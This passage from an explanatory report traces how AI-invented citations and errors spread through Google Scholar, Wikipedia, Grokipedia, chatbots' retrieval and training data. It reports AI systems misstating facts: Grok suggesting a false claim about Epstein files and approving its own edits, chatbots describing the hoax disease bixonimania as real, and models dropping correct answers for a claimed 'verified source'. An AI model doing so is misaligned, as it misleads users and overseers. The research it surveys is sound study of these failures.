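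He admits that these papers came from very poor outlets and that their dates may be wrong, so the example alone does not prove that such references predate AI. Xu and colleagues provide firmer evidence. In every year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of the conference papers they examined had a citation that was untraceable or badly wrong. The share was no higher in the first two years of ChatGPT than before, and jumped only in 2025.

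Sakai and colleagues found a more recent case. Google Scholar listed a paper about tricking language models with distracting prompts, supposedly from a major 2024 conference. The conference publishes all its papers, and this one was not among them. At least two other papers had still cited it.

A citation-only entry doesn't prove that a reference was invented. Xu and colleagues found one for a 2018 paper on computer hardware that one group of researchers kept citing. They found no trace of the paper itself and suspect it may be an internal document that outsiders can't see.

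Zhao and colleagues counted references that matched no real publication but had already appeared in Google Scholar, either as a citation-only entry or as a title mentioned in another paper. The share of such references has climbed steeply since 2024 in all four collections. This is good evidence that indexes are taking in invented references, but weaker evidence that authors are copying them, because the count includes titles with only one mention, which a single paper with an invented reference can produce.

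The team knew that Google Scholar might list an invented reference just because one paper had cited it, so in their main audit they accepted a citation-only entry as a real work only if it had at least three citations. This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it would have classified Tay's example, with 43 citations, as real. The team found similar trends with other thresholds, so the rule probably has little effect on their total, but it prevents their method from detecting the most widely copied invented references.

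According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to avoid this weakness by showing only references that they can match to a work they hold. But they may still match an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title and wrongly credit that paper with a citation.

Two papers can also share an invented reference through the duplication that Haber describes, without one copying the other. The experiment by Topaz and colleagues counts against this explanation, at least for biomedical references. In 50 of their test passages, the original authors had cited a work that did not exist. When the models invented a reference for the same gap, it was usually a different one. The titles had an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched. So if two biomedical papers share an invented reference, copying is the likelier explanation. But the researchers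 compared the models' answers with published inventions, not with one another, and two people who ask the same model the same question might well get the same answer.

Topaz has also said that other papers already cite some of the invented references in the *Lancet* audit, and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments. Columbia Nursing's article quotes him on this but gives no number. Knowing exactly where an invention began would help prove that it spread by copying. Researchers knew this for bixonimania, an invented disease, because they had planted papers about it themselves.

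### An illustration: when does copying sustain itself?

A simple model, like those epidemiologists use for infections, shows how much the rate of copying matters. Its numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose that *k* later papers cite each paper containing a certain invented reference. Each of them copies the reference with probability *c*, and authors or editors catch a share *v* of the copies before publication. Each appearance of the reference then leads, on average, to this many new ones:

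R = *kc*(1 − *v*)

If R is less than 1, each generation of copies is smaller than the last. The expected number of appearances, counting the first, is 1 + R + R² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − R). If R is greater than 1, the reference can keep spreading as long as people keep citing the papers that contain it.

| Citing papers (*k*) | Chance of copying (*c*) | Share caught (*v*) | R | Expected appearances |
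|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 12% | 0 | 1.2 | No limit |
| 10 | 12% | 30% | 0.84 | About 6 |

In the first row, 60% of invented references are never copied, because all ten citing papers happen to leave them out. In the second row, about two-thirds still die out by chance after a few copies, and the rest account for all the growth. Catching more than a sixth of copies would stop that growth, so catching 30% is enough. A check can therefore miss most copies and still prevent a runaway cascade, but it would have to be much better to keep invented references out of print altogether.

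The model leaves out the index, where authors can pick up a reference from a citation-only entry without having seen any paper that cites it. If each appearance led to an average of half an extra copy this way, R in the first row would double to 1, the threshold at which the reference sustains itself. The index may also lower *v*, since an editor who looks up a much-cited invented reference in Google Scholar will find it there. Real papers also differ greatly in how often they are cited, so an invented reference in a popular survey is much more likely to be copied than one in a paper with few readers.

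Nobody has measured R for invented references, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest it has been low. The ten faulty citations that recurred most often in their conference papers account for only 48 of about 740, and most of the others appeared once. Several of the ten, like *AugMix*, are garbled versions of real works. This is reassuring, but many of the invented references date from 2025, and the papers that might copy them are only now coming out.

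## How do errors pass between encyclopedias and AI systems?

A false statement looks more credible once it appears in an encyclopedia, just as an invented reference looks more real once Google Scholar lists it. Wikipedia matters most because journalists consult it constantly and nearly every large language model has been trained on it. Anyone can add a sentence to an article, and it stays until somebody else removes it. Nobody signs the article, so Wikipedia doesn't ratify text as a court does, but other editors are much less likely to remove a sentence if it cites a published source.

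### The Brazilian aardvark

The footnote is a good safeguard unless the source got its information from Wikipedia. Sometimes an editor adds an unsourced statement, a reporter copies it without attribution, and another editor then cites the news story as its source. After that, anyone who wants to delete the statement has to dispute a published news story. The cartoonist Randall Munroe called this "citogenesis" in 2011.

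In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old American student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add as a private joke that people also called it the Brazilian aardvark. Hundreds of websites, several newspapers and some university press books repeated the name, and the Wikipedia article came to cite a 2010 story in The Telegraph as the source for the name. It stayed in the article until The New Yorker revealed the joke in May 2014.

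Wikipedia keeps a dated copy of every edit, so an investigator can show that the joke came before the newspaper story. Few of the institutions described so far keep records as useful. By 2014 some people did call coatis Brazilian aardvarks, so repetition had made the claim about the name partly true, which it cannot do for a claim about a court ruling or a drug.

### AI text on Wikipedia

A chatbot makes the first step of this process easier, and it can also invent the citation. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two AI detectors on newly created articles. They set the detectors to wrongly flag only 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of German, French and Italian ones. Allowing for false alarms, at least 4% of the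 new English articles probably contained a good deal of AI text. The flagged articles tended to be worse than average, and many were self-promotional or pushed one side of a controversy.

That estimate is two years old, and nobody seems to have published a newer one for Wikipedia alone. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers the whole web, using a sample of more than 5 million pages. The share containing AI text rose from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. This figure is a poor guide to Wikipedia, because AI text was least common on the pages most central to the web's network of links, and other sites link to Wikipedia more than to almost any other site.

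Neither study counted errors, but Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches people to edit Wikipedia, has looked for them more directly. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how its staff spot-checked newcomers' citations to make sure they were real. By January 2026 the organization was warning that AI-written passages often could not be verified against the sources they cited, a problem the CorMedix opinion also had.

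English Wikipedia has tightened its rules twice. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete an article without the usual long discussion if it shows clear signs that no person reviewed the AI's output. Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* describes two such signs. One is a leftover phrase addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your article about". The other is an obviously false source, such as a book that doesn't exist or a paper on beetles cited in an article on computer science.

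The second change, in March 2026, replaced a guideline that had banned only new articles that a model wrote from scratch. The new guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite any article content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided it adds no content, and may use one to translate from another language's Wikipedia. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. The German edition had adopted its own broad ban in February with almost two-thirds of the votes, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

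These rules are hard to enforce because, as the English guideline warns, some people write like chatbots. Since September 2026 a filter has logged edits whose citations may have come from AI, and Wikipedia's editing tool has warned people who paste in text with hidden traces of a chatbot. These tools are only a little help, since they will mainly catch careless contributors. Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content explains that someone can restore text removed on suspicion after checking that the sources are reliable and support what it states, which the original contributor failed to do.

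### Editions with hardly any editors

Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and the English edition's rules apply only to that edition. Some editions have almost nobody to enforce any rules. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but in two decades only one or two Greenlanders contributed to the Greenlandic edition. People who did not speak the language wrote nearly all the articles. They first used experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later tools such as Google Translate, and the result was often nonsense.

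Kenneth Wehr, the only active administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, had studied the language and spent his time there finding and deleting machine-made text. Most of what remained was short or unintelligible. He eventually asked for the edition to be closed, and in 2025 the committee responsible for Wikipedia's language editions agreed, partly because the machine-made text could misrepresent the language. Any articles worth keeping were to go to the Incubator, a site for trial editions.

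The Wikipedia edition in Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada related to Greenlandic, has the same problem. MIT Technology Review estimated in 2025 that more than two-thirds of its pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. People can also cause this problem without machine translation. In 2020 a Reddit user noticed that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written many thousands of articles for the Scots edition. This had gone on for several years because too few Scots speakers were reading the articles to object.

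A bad article does much more damage in a small Wikipedia edition than in a large one. A thousand bad articles would be one in 7,000 on English Wikipedia, which has about 7 million articles, but two-thirds of an edition with 1,500. A developer building an English model can also draw on books, newspapers and most of the web, whereas in some languages Wikipedia supplies a large part of the text that is easy to collect.

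Machine translation could create a loop of errors between encyclopedias and AI systems. A contributor runs an English article through a poor machine translator and posts the result in an encyclopedia's edition in another language. A developer later collects that edition as a sample of how people write the language, and the next translator learns the earlier one's mistakes as correct usage. Another contributor then uses the new translator to write more articles, and the loop can continue without a speaker of the language reading any of the text.

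The loop is plausible, and people do take each step in it, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on Greenlandic. Measuring it would require training one translation program with the Wikipedia articles and another without them, then having Greenlandic speakers compare the results. Bad translations alone prove little, because the experimental programs were producing nonsense before there was much machine-made Greenlandic to learn from. Wikipedia is also not the only source of Greenlandic text, since Greenland's government and newspapers publish in the language. The risk is greater for languages where Wikipedia is nearly the only source. Closing a Wikipedia edition, like withdrawing a court opinion, leaves existing copies in circulation, including those that developers have already downloaded.

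### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers biased to the left. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and edits the articles. The site had 885,279 articles the day after launch, according to Fortune (2025), and now has more than 6 million.

Much of Grokipedia's text began on Wikipedia. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, has reviewed Grokipedia's articles about himself. His *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) quotes Musk's account of telling Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete." Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* found that more than half of the entries largely follow Wikipedia, and that Grok had significantly rewritten a smaller group, often on sensitive topics.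 Grokipedia can therefore inherit Wikipedia's errors as well as add its own.

Adair counted 32 errors in the article about him, which is labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Only seven looked like details Grok had made up. A second article confuses him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002, and credits one man with both managing the Chicago White Sox and winning a Pulitzer Prize. Wikipedia's article on Adair had no errors, though it is only an eighth as long. This is only one biography, but Adair is unusually well qualified to check it.

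Grokipedia also cites weaker sources on average. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two sites using Wikipedia editors' ratings of publications they often discuss. Sources rated "generally reliable" made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while "generally unreliable" ones made up 2.9% and 5.4%. Some of those ratings do reflect judgments Musk objects to, but the researchers also found more low-quality sources on Grokipedia when they used outside ratings.

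Readers can only suggest changes to a Grokipedia article, through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them. In the first months the typical decision took about three minutes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Grok was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people, but these rates don't measure whether it rejected the right ones. A day after the US government released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, when in fact they mentioned him several times.

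The same model writes the articles, proposes changes and approves them, so a mistake from its training can affect all three steps. Its approval therefore adds little more support for a claim than a copy of the claim would.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, looked at 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April. 13,002 suggestions were waiting by August, including requests to add that SpaceX had gone public. To see whether Grok was still changing articles out of public view, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after reviews stopped, and found the same text in every pair. They also found that the public log now listed many accepted edits as rejected, apparently because a mass rewrite in March had removed the passages those edits were attached to. Updates resumed in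 late September, according to Adair.

### How often do chatbots cite Grokipedia?

In January 2026 The Guardian asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's model GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Muntinga (2026). The subjects included the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and the historian Richard Evans, who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving in a libel trial, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump.

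A citation shows that a chatbot retrieved a page, but not that it repeated an error. The Guardian's test provides some evidence of both. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT repeated claims that others had already disproved, and Evans had complained of several false statements in his Grokipedia entry. Some answers also seemed to draw on Grokipedia without listing it, according to Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*.

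The newspaper chose its questions, so the nine citations don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing data, ran a much bigger test. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reports that, of 13.6 million prompts, more than 263,000 (about 2%) produced a ChatGPT answer that cited Grokipedia, and 2.9 million (about 21%) produced one that cited English Wikipedia. Google's and Microsoft's systems also cited Grokipedia, mostly on obscure factual questions, where a reader is least likely to notice a mistake.

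*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reports that by March the company had counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems. Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations, but about 1,600 times as much traffic from search engines. Relative to search traffic, then, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Chatbots may be bringing Grokipedia's articles to many people who would never visit the site. However, these counts all date from early 2026, and OpenAI has since replaced the model that The Guardian tested.

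OpenAI told The Guardian that its web search draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and applies safety filters to links associated with serious harm. In Notebookcheck's fuller account, the company also said that it filters out low-credibility information. OpenAI didn't explain why Grokipedia passed these filters, and a filter for dangerous links wouldn't stop an ordinary factual mistake. xAI has answered several news outlets' questions about Grokipedia with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude also cited the site, do not seem to have replied publicly.

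A chatbot that cites both encyclopedias may also present one source as two. Law's team compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.79, against about 0.62 for mismatched pairs. If Grok had copied the coati article in 2013, a chatbot could have cited two encyclopedias as evidence for the Brazilian aardvark. Partly for this reason, Wikipedia's editors have told contributors not to use Grokipedia as a source. There seems to be no documented case of an AI error passing from a chatbot into Wikipedia, then to Grokipedia and back into a chatbot's answer.

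### Volunteers or a model?

Supporters of open editing stress that readers can see how a Wikipedia article was written and can change it themselves. DiResta and Robertson quote an analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* arguing that openness lets people see and contest bias, whereas automated authorship hides it inside a model. Grokipedia's five-month halt supports this argument, because people kept submitting corrections that went unprocessed and had no other way to fix an article.

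The case for AI-generated encyclopedia articles rests on speed and reach. Wikipedia's volunteers are overworked, and the coati joke stayed on the site for six years. Adair would give Grok's prose a D, but he thinks Grok finds details in obscure corners of the internet and can add balance. Wikipedia's article about him includes no criticism of his work, and the site's conflict-of-interest policy stops him from improving the article. DiResta and Robertson agree that many Grokipedia articles are thorough and well structured.

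Musk's argument is more about bias than error, and *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) only partly supports it. Posztos compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it, but this was true for only about half of Democrats. The most liberal politicians' biographies moved further left, whereas a correction for left-wing bias should have moved nearly all the biographies to the right.

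Nobody seems to have planted the same errors in both encyclopedias and timed the corrections, so the comparison rests on individual cases. In those cases, open editing works better once somebody has noticed a mistake, because that person can fix it, give a reason and leave a record. Neither system has a clear advantage on pages that nobody reads, and both sites have many of them. A model could help there by checking every cited source and flagging the ones that don't support the text for a human editor. German Wikipedia bans AI-written articles but allows the use of AI to look for errors.

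## Do AI systems that look up sources repeat errors that institutions have accepted?

When ChatGPT cited Grokipedia, it had searched the web for pages to base its answer on. Developers add retrieval to chatbots and research tools to reduce hallucinations, since a model that can retrieve a statute doesn't have to guess the wording. But if the retrieved document is wrong, an answer that follows it will be wrong too.

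Nobody seems to have traced a real error that an institution accepted, such as the false quotations in the June CorMedix opinion, into a retrieval system's answers. The best evidence comes from a hoax about an invented disease and from experiments in which researchers changed the label on a claim.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether screens can turn eyelids pink. The system turns the question into one or more searches and runs them on an index that may cover millions of documents. It can look for passages that use the same words or have a similar meaning. To search by meaning, a program converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on related subjects get similar numbers.

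This first search has to be fast, so it is crude. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a 2025 paper on language models in search, explains that many systems then use a slower model to improve the order of the results. This is often a language model, which may score documents one by one, compare them in pairs or sort a whole list. The system then gives the top-ranked passages, often with their titles or web addresses, to the model that writes the answer and adds citations.

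A citation doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited page. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) describes research by Dassen and colleagues in which models wrote the answer first and found citations for it afterward in up to 57% of cases.

A document's origin and form can affect its chances of being cited at several points. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that when AI search engines cited the same sites as Google or Bing, those sites were most often the top search result. This gives an advantage to a court or ministry whose pages rank first. But most of the AI engines tended to cite less popular sites than Google and Bing did, so obscure pages can be cited too.

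Dates also affect how models rank sources. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) changed only the dates on passages and had seven models rank them. All seven favored newer dates, and one passage moved 95 places. The preference was weaker in the larger models, and all seven are now old. Favoring recent text should help corrections, which are newer than the errors they correct, but it also helps new documents that repeat old errors. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* cites evidence that some search models also favor AI-written text, which would give a hallucination an advantage before any institution had adopted it.

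### The invention of bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students where chatbots get their information. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they posted two blog posts and two preprints. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she made up a university and a researcher because she expected both to make the information rank higher.

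Anyone who read the preprints could tell that they were fake. The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on April 26, states that "this entire paper is made up". It credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding and thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on May 6, describes a trial on 50 "made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI. Both preprints give blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometers, a range that is mostly green, yellow, orange and red.

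Chatbots repeated the hoax anyway. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about eyelid color. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens.

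The dates suggest that at least the earliest answers came from retrieval, although she presents the hoax mainly as a lesson about training data. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, and developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it, so a chatbot that knew of the disease in April had probably found it by searching. The first preprint did not come out until the last days of April, so some of the answers may have relied only on blog posts.

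Retrieval may also explain how a chatbot could miss such obvious jokes. A retrieval system may give the chatbot only the abstract or a few paragraphs of a paper. Neither preprint's abstract includes an admission that the paper is fake, so a person who read only the abstract might have been fooled too. The first abstract reports that the disease affects about one person in 90,000 and that software could detect it with 92% accuracy. That paper's admission comes much later, just after the results repeat the 92% figure.

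### A journal accepts the disease

In November 2024 the hoax reached *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. For *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. While discussing screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light, said research on the mechanism was underway, and cited one of the preprints.

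The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. According to Futurism, a reporter from *Nature* had asked about the paper. In the retraction notice, the journal acknowledged three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. On April 10, three days after *Nature* published its story, the server withdrew the second preprint for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The preprint had been online for nearly two years.

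Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the *Cureus* paper made bixonimania rank even higher and made models more likely to treat it as real. That is plausible, but she gave no before-and-after measurements. The chatbots' answers were also so unstable that asking once before the paper and once after it could have shown a change in either direction by chance. Futurism reports that ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* in 2026 as probably a made-up or fringe label, then described it as real a few days later.

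Chatbots described the disease as real about seven months before any journal did, so ratification was not necessary for them to repeat the error. The hoax is much weaker evidence about how much ratification increases such repetition, because every chatbot that found the *Cureus* paper could also have found the earlier material.

Bixonimania was also a deliberate human invention rather than an AI error, though a retrieval system given the text would have no obvious way to tell the difference. The lack of competing information matters more. Nobody had heard of bixonimania, so nobody had written that it was false, and a search for the name could find only the hoax. An invented precedent is similar. Before the appeal court exposed *Twigg*, a search for it as a pet custody case would have found mostly documents that presented it as real. But a search for a real case that a court has misquoted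 can also find the case itself, so the hoax is a poor guide to errors like those in the CorMedix opinion.

### Changing the source but not the claim

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how an institution's name affects which of two conflicting facts a model prefers. The study gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 7,440 pairs of tables. The tables in each pair described the same fictional person, building or other subject but disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not already know the answer. The study measured how each model's preference changed when one table named, for example, a civil registry as its source and the other named a social media user.

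All the models favored a table with a named source over one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Of the 13 models, 11 favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The ranking held when the models had the option to respond that the question had no answer, though most rarely used it.

But repetition could outweigh the government's name. When Schuster and colleagues showed models a user's table twice, preferences moved toward it by an average of 30 percentage points, and every model then favored it over the government's table. Two copies attributed to different users moved preferences by 34 points, but listing both users above a single copy moved them by only 6. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people vouching for the claim.

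This is the mistake of treating copies as independent records. It suggests that an accepted error is most likely to win out over other retrieved claims when it has both an institution's name and many copies. An error in a court order would have both if several newspapers repeated it. Repetition can also favor the correct answer if most of the retrieved passages are right. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Further training combined with such an instruction reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model.

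The experiment is well controlled but somewhat artificial. The models had to choose an answer immediately, without reasoning, and had only the label to base their choice on. Favoring the registry was sensible under these conditions, since a registry is more likely than a stranger to have someone's date of birth right.

Telling a language model that a wrong answer comes from a verified source can make it give up a correct one. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note reversed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct. Gemini-3.1-Pro was unaffected, so this weakness is not inevitable. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the claim of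 verification changed the most, so the effect did not come merely from mentioning a wrong answer.

Most of the models were less easily swayed by a user who claimed to be an expert. To see why, Kumar and Chopra looked for patterns of internal activity that appeared when a source or a user endorsed an answer. In three open-weight models, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11. These results suggest that developers' efforts to train models not to agree with whatever users tell them may do little to stop models from accepting false documents.

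Removing the source pattern also helped when the researchers put the false endorsement in a block laid out like a retrieved document, but they did not run a live search. They did not test whether the altered models still accepted corrections from good sources. This gap is important because a model that ignores all sources would resist accepted errors but gain nothing from retrieval. The endorsement in the experiment was also false, since nobody had verified anything. A signed court order that repeats an AI error is still a genuine court order, so a system that checked its origin would find nothing wrong.

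Two other experiments found that the effect grew with the source's standing. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions, with endorsements from people at four levels of expertise. Wrong endorsements misled the models more as the stated expertise rose, and made them more confident in their wrong answers. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that four models moved further toward clearly false claims as the supposed source became more prestigious, up to the World Health Organization. When the claims were stated in absolute terms, the effect reversed, and the WHO's name made the models more resistant.

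### Do citations make models more gullible?

The largest of these experiments had more mixed results. Khurana and colleagues wrote 220,564 prompts that paired true and false claims with real and invented citations, and tested seven models on all or some of them. On average, adding either kind of citation made every model less accurate. But when the claim was false and the citation invented, the effect varied by model. Error rates fell by roughly 7 to 14 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1, as if the citation had led them to check the claim more closely. Error rates rose by up to about 5 points for three other models and hardly changed for the seventh.

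Errors increased most, by 3 to 22 points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. Khurana and colleagues treat this as a sign of the citation's authority, but a model that deferred to the citation would have answered correctly. Perhaps the models doubted the claim because they did not recognize the source. If so, an invented reference in a government report could also make a model reject the true statement it is attached to.

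The prestige of the journal or other venue made almost no difference, and legal claims were less affected than claims in other fields. The finding on prestige seems to conflict with the strong preference for institutions that Schuster and colleagues found, possibly because their models had to choose between two unfamiliar facts, while a model could assess many of Khurana and colleagues' claims from its training. Labels probably matter most on subjects that a model's training covered least, which are also the subjects where its user is most likely to need a source.

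### Clinical notes and casual posts

An official-looking format may influence models much as an institution's name does. In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues asked models to identify anything medically wrong in three kinds of text containing false medical claims: real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from online forums, and short cases written by doctors. One altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk.

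The models accepted the false claims nearly a third of the time. The rate was about 46% for clinical language and 9% for casual language, according to Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically*. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the same difference to where the claims appeared to come from.

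That interpretation goes too far, because the discharge notes and forum posts contained different claims. A model may reject the claim that rectal garlic boosts immunity because its training data includes people debunking it, whereas few people have debunked the advice to drink cold milk for a bleeding esophagus. A fair test of the effect of clinical language would swap the claims, putting the garlic claim in a discharge note and the milk claim in a Reddit post.

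Another part of the study kept the claims the same while changing the argument for them, so it provides better evidence that authority itself has an effect. Appeals to authority made models more likely to accept false claims in the discharge notes and the doctors' cases, but made no material difference for forum posts. Appeals to popularity reduced overall acceptance to about one in eight. Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%.

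Even the reports on this study differ on how many models it included. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the lead researchers' institution, gives the number as nine, while Reuters and the University of Nebraska Medical Center give it as 20. A system that always used the most official source would probably report the wrong number.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers may well encounter accepted errors through AI tools that search legal databases. In *Hallucination Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading tools of this kind hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, as UNC Law Library notes. The tests began in 2024, so those rates are out of date, but the problem persists. The library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as an example. Hicks noted that even the strongest models still sometimes rely on decisions that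 have been set aside.

None of these findings shows how often a tool repeats a mistake already in a court's opinion. A better model should invent less, but if it also follows its sources more closely, it may repeat more of their errors. A test that checks only whether the cited passage supports the answer would mark the repeated error as correct.

Researchers could test this directly with the withdrawn CorMedix opinion, which got the decision in *Dang v. Amarin* backward. They could give a tool a small library containing that opinion and the real decision, then ask what the court in *Dang* decided. They could repeat the question with the withdrawn opinion removed, and again with its text presented as a law firm's blog post. Comparing the answers from the opinion and blog post versions would show how much the court's name affects the results. A fourth version could put a warning label like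 those on Westlaw and Lexis at the top of the opinion, to test whether the model receives the warning when the tool retrieves a passage from page 20.

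## What do models learn from training data that contains accepted errors?

Removing the CorMedix opinion from a model that learned from it is much harder than removing it from a retrieval tool's library, which takes one deletion. Training adjusts the model to better predict each token (a word or part of a word) in the corpus, whether the token comes from a court opinion or a forum post. An official record therefore gets no extra weight at this stage unless the developer includes more records like it or trains on it several times.

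### Official records in a training corpus

Most developers keep their training corpora secret, but some researchers publish theirs. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1* and trained two models on a filtered version. The text includes 6.7 million court cases, millions of research papers, the English Wikipedia, and US government publications such as transcripts of congressional hearings.

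To decide how much of each source to use, they trained a separate small model on each of the larger sources and tested it on general knowledge and common sense. Sources whose models did well got more weight. They assumed the smaller sources were good. In one pass through the resulting mixture, a model trained on the favored sources six times but on only a quarter of the text from some others. The first of the two final models made one pass, and the second made about two.

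| Source | Times used per pass | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from many fields (peS2o) | 6 | 27.4% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 6 | 8.6% |
| PubMed Central | 1 | 3.7% |
| arXiv papers | 6 | 2.9% |
| US court opinions | 1 | 1.9% |
| UK parliamentary debates | 6 | 1.4% |
| US regulatory documents | 6 | 0.8% |
| US Government Publishing Office | ¼ | 0.2% |

Research papers made up about a third of the training text, so an error in a journal would generally have had more influence than one in a court opinion. A short final stage used only sources that the researchers considered high-quality. It raised the share of Wikipedia and its sister sites to 15.3% of the text and excluded court opinions and government documents. These choices reflect how well each source prepared a model for tests, not the source's authority or accuracy.

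The shares are probably not typical. Most of the web isn't openly licensed, so official records should make up a larger share of this corpus than of a commercial one. Kandpal and colleagues also gathered most of the text in late 2024, before the CorMedix and Mississippi rulings.

Their filters removed text in other languages, badly scanned pages, toxic language and personal details, but none checked whether statements were true. Another step removed near-duplicates, defined as documents that share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. If a court reissued a long opinion after fixing two sentences, this step would probably treat the versions as duplicates and keep one, and nothing in the procedure favors the corrected version.

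Kandpal and colleagues avoided datasets written by language models because the copyright status of such text is unsettled, but they could not exclude AI text that an author had put into a journal article. They also transcribed 470,000 hours of YouTube videos with speech recognition software, so the corpus includes many machine-made transcripts of the kind that caused problems in *Williams*.

### Model collapse

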